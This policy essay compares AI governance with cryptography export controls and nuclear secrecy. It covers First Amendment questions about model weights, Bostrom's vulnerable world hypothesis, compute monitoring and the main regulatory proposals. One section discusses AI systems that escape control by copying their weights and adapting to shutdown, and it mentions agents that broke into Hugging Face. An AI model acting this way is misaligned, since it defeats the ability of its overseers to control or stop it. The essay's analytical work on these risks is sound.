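Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, resembles AI more closely than nuclear physics does. By the late 1970s banks and computer companies needed it, university researchers were publishing new methods, and anyone could write them as computer programs. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had had the subject almost to itself. It feared that foreign governments would read the new research, realise how weak their codes were and replace them. It also feared that researchers might stumble on methods the US government was using in secret.

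In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the academic research on cryptography. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control of all such research. The NSF had already looked into this and found no such directive, and one of the visitors said the NSA would have to get a law passed. In July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a professional engineering society, warning that researchers who discussed their work could be breaking the arms export laws. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

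The NSA also used patent law. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the Patent Office to forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if the head of a defence agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. These secrecy orders applied much more broadly than the Restricted Data category. More than 6,000 were in force at the end of 1958, and the number stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the next two decades. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

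In 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders against George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device with NSF money, and against Carl Nicolai and three partners, who had invented a radio scrambler. After newspapers reported on Davida's case, the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error. Inman had approved the Nicolai order himself because his advisers disagreed and he thought doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security. Neither order was still in force when he testified to Congress in 1980.

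The Justice Department had meanwhile told the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get approval before disclosing their own ideas. It thought review before publication might be lawful with precise standards and proper safeguards. Inman disagreed. He told Congress that people hire lawyers to back up what they have already decided, and he said the opinion didn't bind his agency.

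Inman wanted powers like those the AEC had over nuclear information, but he settled for persuasion. He opened talks with universities, and in 1981 a study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Nobody had to follow the NSA's advice, and academic cryptography kept growing.

### How the export controls ended

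Export rules gave the government much more control over commercial products. Encryption equipment was on the Munitions List, alongside weapons, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. Few people objected at first, when exports were small. American companies exported only $1.8 million of such equipment in fiscal year 1979. By the mid-1990s ordinary office software and web browsers contained encryption, and much of the American software industry needed a licence to export its products.

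The government generally let companies sell encryption products abroad only if the products used short keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker who tries them one by one will find the right one after about half of them on average. The usual limit for exports was 40 bits, which gives about 1.1 trillion keys. Many American customers got 128-bit keys, which multiply the attacker's work by 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

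In 1993 the Clinton administration tried another approach, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to provide strong encryption for telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and give their halves to investigators who had legal authority to listen. Companies and civil liberties groups objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking investigators' access. Hardly anyone bought the phones, and the project ended within a few years.

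The State Department allowed people to export a textbook containing encryption programs, but not a disk with the same programs. Supporters of PGP, a free program for encrypting email, published its code as a set of books. Volunteers abroad scanned the pages and turned them back into working software.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court because he wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student in California, without a licence. According to the appeals court's history of the case, a trial judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. President Clinton then moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, and Bernstein won again in 1997. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of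 States (District Court of California)* calls that ruling the leading case on encryption.

The government appealed and lost, two votes to one, in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority objected that officials had "boundless discretion" over what scientists could publish, with too few procedural safeguards. They stressed that their holding was narrow and did not rule that all software is expressive. That June the government asked for a rehearing, according to EFF, the digital rights group that supported Bernstein. The court agreed and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is no longer binding.

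Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government could still regulate what code does if it had a good enough reason, and it sent the case back to the trial judge.

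By then the government had lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption. New rules in January 2000 let companies sell most retail encryption products abroad, at any strength, after a review. They also let people post source code online if they notified the government. Neither Bernstein nor Junger got a final court decision on the old rules.

For most of the 1990s, the export controls left foreign customers of American software companies with weaker encryption. This presumably made the NSA's work easier, though outsiders can't measure by how much. The controls also harmed the public, because some software kept the weak export settings long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit them.

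Commercial pressure probably did more to end the controls than the courts did. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors whose governments had looser rules, and online shopping needed strong encryption. The weaker keys were also becoming insecure. In 1998 EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. AI companies today have far more revenue at stake than the encryption companies did. But officials would have a better argument for restricting a downloadable model that is good at hacking, because it can be used to hurt people who never chose to have it, while strong encryption mostly protects the people who use it.

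### Are model weights speech?

The government's chances in court depend on how judges classify what it wants to restrict. In rough outline, they could apply one of these tests:

- **Not speech.** The government needs only a rational reason for the rule, which is an easy test to pass.
- **Speech, but the rule targets what it does.** The government needs an important interest, and the rule must not burden speech much more than necessary. Lawyers call this intermediate scrutiny.
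- **Speech, and the rule targets what it communicates.** The government needs a compelling interest and must choose the least restrictive way to serve it. This is strict scrutiny, and most rules fail it.
- **A licence before publication.** If the material is speech, courts also demand clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge.

Most of the scholarly argument is about a model's outputs. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that they are protected because people have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse to do, much as an editor decides what to print. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, also concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected.

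Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reply that speech requires somebody who means something by it. They argue that a model has no intentions, so its outputs aren't speech and users can't have a right to receive them as speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without asking whether the foreign senders had any rights. That ruling supports Barthold, but the senders were people who meant something by what they sent.

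Publishing a model's weights looks more like distributing a machine than making a statement, because nobody reads the billions of numbers. The judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but people don't use weights that way.

A digital recording of a symphony, like a model's weights, is a long list of numbers that no listener could read, and the First Amendment surely protects it. But the recording contains one fixed performance, whereas weights can produce an essay, a recipe or a working cyberattack, depending on what the user asks for. Researchers have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection when they publish weights so that others can check a scientific result.

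An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues against a general right to distribute model weights. It also describes the opposing view of digital rights groups led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which have warned the Commerce Department that export controls on published weights could be unconstitutional. In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), the Abundance Institute likewise tells the department that the First Amendment limits its power over the publication and use of open models. Another Lawfare article argues that rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny.

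Courts have said very little so far about whether an AI model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida heard a case that a mother brought against the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that a model's output is speech, and she let the mother pursue claims that the app was a defective product. Lyons describes this as the first court to face the question, and the case settled without a final answer. An answer may come sooner from lawsuits over laws that make AI companies disclose information. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, treat California as an early test.

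Even some people who want the courts to protect frontier AI don't think the encryption cases are enough. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who wants lawyers to look for strong cases but dismisses "code is speech" as "copium", slang for a comforting delusion.

A likely outcome is that courts will treat model weights as speech but still allow some limits on publishing them. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court that treated weights this way would allow a narrow rule against a demonstrated danger, but would be much less likely to accept a rule based on a general fear of AI.

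### Restricted Data for AI

If Congress copied the nuclear definition as closely as it could, Restricted Data for AI might mean all data concerning the design, training or use of models above some level of capability, the production of the chips that train them, or the use of such models to provide commercial services. The last category corresponds to nuclear energy. All this data would be secret until an official released it.

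| Item | How a court would probably treat a ban | Government's chances |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a frontier model | Speech at most in part; rule aimed at function | Fair, if the danger is specific |
| Source code for a training program | Speech, with a licence as prior restraint | Poor without strict safeguards |
| Paper on halving the compute for training | Speech, with a ban as prior restraint | Poor |
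| Two researchers talking at a conference | Speech, with strict scrutiny | Poor |
| The same talk, if one had signed a government secrecy agreement | Breach of a promise | Good |
| A company's notes on using a model in its business | Speech, with strict scrutiny | Very poor |

The paper on halving compute poses the hardest problem for a government that relies on chip controls, because better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. But it contains mathematics and experimental results, which are ordinary scientific speech. To block its publication, the government would have to show something like the direct and immediate harm that Warren accepted in 1979. A paper that reduces the compute needed for every kind of model is at least one step further from a disaster than a description of a hydrogen bomb. The government would have a stronger case against a paper on how to remove a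 particular model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

Even if the courts approved government review before publication, the amount of material would be a problem. Researchers submitted more than 20,000 papers to a single AI conference, NeurIPS, in 2025. Officials could exempt most of them in advance, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with most of physics in 1948. But somebody would still have to decide which papers concerned models above the threshold, and a method tested on a small model often works on a large one. Careful researchers might keep quiet, even in conversation, since they can't submit every remark to an official before making it.

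Congress could reduce these problems by limiting the law to the weights of the most capable models and a short list of dangerous methods. Such a law would have a much better chance in court, but it would leave general methods unrestricted, so other developers could keep catching up. Governments that agreed by treaty to restrict AI research would face the same choice between a broad law and a narrow one when they wrote the treaty into domestic law.

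The table suggests that voluntary agreements, like the one the AEC made with KMS, would be an easier route. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the government could enforce a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publishing it. Officials could offer AI companies contracts, computing power or secret information about threats, and ask in return for clearances and review of publications. Such agreements could restrict speech heavily, but they would mostly bind the companies and employees who signed them. An independent researcher or a foreign laboratory could still publish the same idea.

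### The policy on fundamental research

Since 1985 the federal government has also had a policy against restricting open science, which President Reagan issued as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the policy, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work rather than place vaguer limits on unclassified research.

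The policy makes an exception for restrictions that other statutes provide for. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time, criticised this exception as a way for the administration to keep control. Later administrations kept the directive. Rice (2001), in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*, confirmed that it would stay in force while the new Bush administration reviewed its export controls. The Defense Department later repeated, in a memo described by the Federation of American Scientists, that classification was the only appropriate control on fundamental research.

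NSDD-189 would protect AI research less than it protects university physics. The directive covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and excludes proprietary work. Much of the most advanced AI research takes place in companies that pay for it themselves and choose to keep the results private, so the directive would mostly protect academic papers. A president can also withdraw it, because it isn't a law.

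### Law in an emergency

Statutes and rulings are a poor guide to what officials would do if they thought an AI disaster was close. After the Second World War, American army intelligence persuaded the main telegraph companies to hand over most of the telegrams entering and leaving the country. Two of the companies, RCA and ITT, continued for thirty years, first for the army and later for the NSA, until Congress began investigating in 1975. Someone who studied only the published law in 1960 would not have known about it.

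Companies may also give in without a legal order. Officials have many ways to pressure an AI developer, as the Pentagon's disputes with AI firms illustrate, and few executives would want to fight a First Amendment case during a crisis. *The Progressive* needed six months and $250,000 to outlast the government, even with help from other newspapers. A researcher who received a letter like the one Joseph Meyer wrote might stop talking about their work.

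Judges can act quickly and defer to the government when the stakes look high enough. A judge issued the temporary order against *The Progressive* within a day. But the government could get that order only because the editors had sent their article to Washington before printing it. If a developer posted a model's weights without warning, a judge would be too late to stop the publication. The government would have to seek orders against the websites hosting the file, then against the people who had downloaded it, many of them in countries where American courts have no power.

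## Theory: what follows when a dangerous technology is easy to acquire

The laws and institutions of the nuclear age dealt with a weapon that is very hard to make. No comparable weapon has ever been easy to make, so studying that case means imagining it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by changing a single fact about physics.

### "Easy nukes"

Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which people could set one off with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A clever science student could then build a bomb as powerful as a real nuclear weapon.

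In this story secrecy fails first. Szilard asks other physicists to keep quiet, as he did in reality, but he can't persuade them without explaining the danger, and each explanation spreads the secret further. Perhaps President Roosevelt bans nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. Students whose departments have closed then speculate about the reason, and some guess it. Physicists in other countries discover the method independently.

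Guarding the materials would work no better. A government could outlaw glass and confiscate batteries, but broken glass would lie around for years, people would hide batteries, and no modern country can do without metal. Extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see the result would blow up many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and give up glass and electricity, while informers and police raids catch anyone who keeps the ingredients. In the pessimistic version, civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb.

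The nuclear analogy relies on a state monopoly, guarded material and secrecy. If a weapon exactly as dangerous as a nuclear bomb were easy to acquire, all three would fail. The government could only watch people, because it would have nothing else to control.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

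1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing something illegal, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly disapproves of it.
2. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have very varied motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

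He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

- Type 1 is "easy nukes", where individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction.
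- Type 2a is "safe first strike", where a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a devastating capability. The Cold War would have been like this if each side could have destroyed the other's missiles and submarines by attacking first.
- Type 2b is "worse global warming", where a great many people each do a little damage because it benefits them, and the total is devastating.
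- Type 0 is an accident, where a technology has a hidden danger and devastates civilisation although everyone involved cooperated and meant well.

Real nuclear weapons mostly raised type 2a problems, which governments dealt with through deterrence, treaties and mutual inspections. Type 1 would require what Bostrom calls preventive policing, the ability to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Types 2a and 2b would require global governance strong enough to bind states that want to opt out. Some type 1 cases would need both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates.

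The danger depends on how much harm a single attempt can do, as well as how easy it is to make one. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions, one success would be enough to end civilisation, and Bostrom expects that this would probably happen within a few years.

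He considers milder remedies before turning to policing. Ending all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous research while speeding up protective research would help, but often only for a while. Threats of punishment don't deter people who don't care what happens to them.

Making people less destructive would reduce the risk only slightly. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a given technology. If the number could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the residual covers only 0.3 of one power, or 5 to 10 percent of the range.

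### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what extremely effective policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. Its cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and software identifies what the wearer is doing and which objects are nearby. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the area. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers.

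Bostrom writes that if this system cost about $140 per person a year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 percent of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would be about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1 percent of output adjusted for purchasing power and slightly over 1 percent at market exchange rates. The $140 is a supposition about where falling prices might lead, since he does not add up the cost of tags, data storage and officers. He thinks the system might even save money by preventing ordinary crime.

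No Cold War security programme monitored people nearly this extensively. Even those the Atomic Energy Commission investigated were not watched by camera at home.

Bostrom says little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, but he names several. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone. People who believed that everything was recorded might become timid and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

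Bostrom also considers building the surveillance system in advance but leaving most of it switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Building early matters because such a system takes years to set up, whereas a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next. To make abuse harder, the system could work only with permission from several independent bodies, each of which would see only the information it needed. Bostrom thinks this may be technically possible, but doesn't say how likely it is in practice.

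Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Critics sometimes treat worldwide surveillance as his recommendation, and his paper's opening summary encourages this reading by saying that civilisation "would need" it to be generally able to cope with such inventions. In the online discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, the essay's author concedes that Bostrom's argument is only *pro tanto*, but thinks that even this narrower claim is wrong.

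### How much policing a given level of access requires

A short calculation makes the link between access and surveillance explicit. Suppose that *N* actors are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each attempts it in a given year with probability *p*. The expected number of attempts a year is *Np*. If every attempt would succeed unless the police stopped it, and they stop a share *q*, the expected number of catastrophes is *Np*(1 − *q*). To hold this number to *e*, they have to stop a share

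*q* = 1 − *e*/(*Np*)

or none at all if *Np* is already no larger than *e*. An attempt might also fail without any help from the police, because the attacker makes a mistake or because defences hold. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds when nobody intervenes, *Np* becomes *Nps*.

The table sets *e* at 0.01, or one catastrophe a century on average. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Actors (*N*) | Yearly chance that each one tries (*p*) | Chance that an attempt works (*s*) | Catastrophes a year without policing | Share police must stop (*q*) |
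|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 100% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100% | 100 | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 1 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0 |

Ten actors is close to the number of states with nuclear weapons. A required share of zero doesn't mean that such a world is safe, because an average of one catastrophe a century implies roughly an even chance of at least one in seventy years. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war, though he adds that scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low. Monitoring citizens would have done little to reduce this danger, because the actors were governments.

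With a million actors, each is ten times less likely to try, but the police have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts. Even if *p* fell by half, they would still have to stop 99.98 percent. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If one actor in a million made an attempt each year, a million actors would make one attempt a year, and the police would have to stop 99 percent of attempts. At that rate, if all eight billion people had the capability, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

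The police also don't know who the hundred attackers are, so they have to watch the whole million. If their methods wrongly flag 1 percent of innocent people, they will have about 10,000 false suspects, or a hundred for each attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up innocent people at that ratio.

Borders make prevention even harder. Suppose 1 percent of the million actors live in countries where nobody watches them. Together, those 10,000 people would make one attempt a year, a hundred times what the target allows, even if police elsewhere stopped every attempt. This is why Bostrom thinks widespread access calls for global governance as well as policing.

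The formula treats attempts as independent, but one successful attack might inspire others and raise *p*. It also treats all catastrophes alike, though people might tolerate a higher *e* for a weapon that destroys a city than for one that ends civilisation.

### What the thought experiment can establish

The "easy nukes" thought experiment shows that methods that contain one technology may not contain another that is equally dangerous.

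Bostrom's story doesn't show whether any real technology is like this. *N*, *p* and *s* are empirical quantities, and he chose a case where *N* is huge and *s* is close to one. He also assumed that the ingredients can't be removed and that nobody has a defence. Few real technologies meet all these conditions, and changing any one can change the result a great deal.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, also objects to the urn metaphor. Technologies build on one another, so he thinks researchers could map in advance where the dangerous ones lie. Governments could then keep particular technologies from being developed. This seems more promising for known lines of research than for unexpected discoveries, and a detailed map of easy ways to destroy civilisation would need guarding.

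### Where AI sits

New frontier models are still much closer to real nuclear weapons than to "easy nukes" in how hard they are to build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they do so only once or twice a year. But the number of people able to use a dangerous model could jump from a few to thousands on the day someone releases its weights. Less capable models are already that widely available.

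*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development. Governments would have to shift their controls from chip factories and the largest data centres to smaller clusters, and then, once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, to every machine that could run it. If a single consumer graphics processor can one day train such a model, Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible.

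According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), finding hidden sites would be the first part of this system to fail as the dangerous quantity of compute shrinks. Counting new chips at the factory and monitoring known data centres would still work reasonably well. The paper measures size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer sees from outside |
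|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A 100-kilowatt site uses about as much electricity as a mid-size business, of which there are millions. Even at the slowest rate of progress in the earlier calculation, the run that needs 160,000 chips would need fewer than 10,000 within three years, and observers can't reliably find sites that small.

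Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 comes from a single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government that deliberately hides its data centres might conceal much larger ones. The analysis also excludes consumer chips.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on sales of personal computers and gaming processors as possible measures, along with compulsory monitoring of some hardware. Such monitoring would be very hard to confine to dangerous uses. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that several harmful campaigns using small AI models needed less compute than every typical business and academic task it examined. One academic experiment used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A compute limit low enough to stop the harmful campaigns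 would therefore also stop a great deal of legitimate work. But these campaigns fall far short of devastating civilisation, and a more destructive capability may need more compute.

Adapting an existing model also takes little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original model. A rule on large training runs would not apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains away its safeguards.

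Barnett concludes that governments should start tracking chips now, while they can do it at a few sites. If he's right about where AI is heading, early controls would be much narrower than late ones. But he admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The same argument could justify new controls every year, whether or not the danger had grown.

AI could also create a type 2a problem between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that rivals can't count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so they are likely to disagree about who is ahead. Monitoring home computers would not reduce that disagreement.

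### Does AI give small groups such power?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction. Bostrom points to Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons, showing that *p* is above zero. But neither group killed large numbers of people with such a weapon, even though Aum had money and trained scientists, which suggests that *s* was low.

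AI might raise *s* by giving an attacker the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) considers a worst case in which frontier systems rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. That would make real nuclear weapons somewhat easier to build, but builders would still need fissile material. Pathogens have no such bottleneck, so AI could come closest to creating "easy nukes" in biology. The formula is a poor fit for the slow, cascading disruption CISAC describes, because there may be no single attempt for the police to stop.

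### Could defences do the work?

In the formula, making attempts a hundred times less likely to succeed helps as much as taking the capability away from 99 percent of the people who have it. Vaccines, better software and protective equipment can lower the odds of success without surveillance of private citizens, and some AI policy proposals build on this idea.

Whether defences can improve that much depends on the danger. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. It adds that if progress in a field reaches a ceiling, defenders lose the advantage of a better model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that work on AI defences may also speed up attacks.

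*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because defence would have to work in every relevant domain. That is a fair objection to relying on defence alone, but surveillance would also have to work in every domain, and partial defences reduce how much surveillance is needed. In the table, lowering the success rate from 100 percent to 1 percent lets the police miss one attempt in a hundred instead of one in ten thousand.

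### Tyranny and abuse

Surveillance might itself cause a catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments trying to prevent misuse could overcorrect and create an entrenched totalitarian regime. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly fear that AI surveillance could make such a regime unshakable. This risk should be counted along with the risk of attacks. If a worldwide monitoring system had a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, and people considered that as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, the system would use up the whole allowance of 0.01 even if it stopped every attack.

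Lesser abuses are more certain. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the researcher Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong oversight often fail to protect people's rights in their surveillance programmes. The secret collection of Americans' telegrams after the Second World War fits this finding.

Ćirković adds that repression may create the people it is supposed to catch, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. His main illustration is fictional, so it can't show how large the effect is. If surveillance made people ten times more likely to attempt an attack, the required share in the table's third row would rise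 from 99.99 to 99.999 percent.

Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built by a frightened government after a disaster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories, so that nobody could read the recordings later. This would protect people's privacy from curious officials, but it would not stop a government from telling the monitors to look for dissidents.

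### When the AI itself is the danger

The calculation so far has counted people who might use a dangerous technology. An AI system may also act against the wishes of whoever holds it. Plutonium in a vault can leak or explode by accident, but it doesn't try to escape. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did something closer to an escape attempt.

Barnett discusses autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of an AI system to obtain computing power, copy its own weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. A system with this ability could still do little harm, but one that was also catastrophically dangerous might be almost impossible to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that explores shutting down the global internet, or disabling electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, as ways to stop such a system. Even the pulses might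 fail, because some data centres are shielded.

Guarding a nuclear stockpile protects it from outsiders and disloyal staff. An institution securing advanced AI would also have to protect its staff, and everyone else, from the system itself. Security clearances don't prevent this danger, because the system could escape even if every employee were loyal. Nationalising the developer would by itself only change who owned the system. It might help if it ended a race between companies, since Bostrom notes that competition can push a developer to launch a system before it is safe, but a race between governments would create the same pressure.

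For this danger, *N* counts AI systems as well as people, and *p* depends on how developers trained the systems. Copies of one model share its flaws, so a million of them could fail in the same way at the same time. Police who were good at catching individual attackers would be poorly prepared for such a failure.

It's uncertain whether more capable systems will resist control in this way. If they might, inspectors would need to study how the developer trains and tests its models, and what the models do inside the company. This is more intrusive than counting chips, but inspections could be limited to a few companies as long as only they can build such systems. Inspections would also have to start before training finished, because developers routinely make many copies of a model during training, and the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a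 portable drive. Barnett says nobody has yet found a way to prove to another government that every copy is gone.

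## Comparison of proposals: what each plan for controlling AI would have to inspect

Governments could inspect AI companies before they release a model, track chips, or watch researchers. They could also leave AI mostly alone and protect whatever attackers would go after. The main plans combine these options differently, largely because the people behind them fear different things.

The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, alongside Amodei's essay, mainly addresses companies releasing dangerous products. Outside evaluators would test the most capable models for risks involving biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could stop a release that looked too dangerous.

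Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, is more worried about China getting ahead. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all mental work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

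Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would provoke an attack. They want rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and to cooperate in keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it.

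Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose attempts to keep AI scarce. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that society should become more resilient to harm.

| Plan | Firms covered | Machines registered | Research restricted | People watched | Enforcer | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
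| US nuclear controls from 1946 | Holders of fissile material, uranium dealers | Production plants, later private reactors | All data on weapons, fissile material and nuclear energy, unless declassified | About 200,000 investigated by the end of 1950 | Atomic Energy Commission, FBI | Public ownership of material for 18 years; secrecy continues |
| Testing and blocking (Anthropic) | Large developers above 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None, though an agency might block a release of weights | Staff, by their own employer | Government agency, perhaps only through courts | Open-ended, with yearly review |
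| Government project (Aschenbrenner) | The project and its contractors | The project's own data centres | The project's secrets | Everyone with access | Security agencies | Until the race is won |
| Deterrence and nonproliferation (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Sellers and owners of high-end AI chips, AI developers | Every high-end AI chip | Release of weights with expert skill in virology | AI company staff; rivals' scientists | Export officials; rival states | Standoff temporary, chip controls open-ended |
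| International halt (Scher and colleagues) | Chip factories, owners of more than 16 top chips | The same owners' chips | Better training methods and chips | Thousands of researchers, perhaps tens of thousands | The US, China and a joint technical body | Unlimited |
| Resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) | None licensed | None | None | Nobody in particular | Existing regulators and courts | Open-ended |

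### Which developers would face testing

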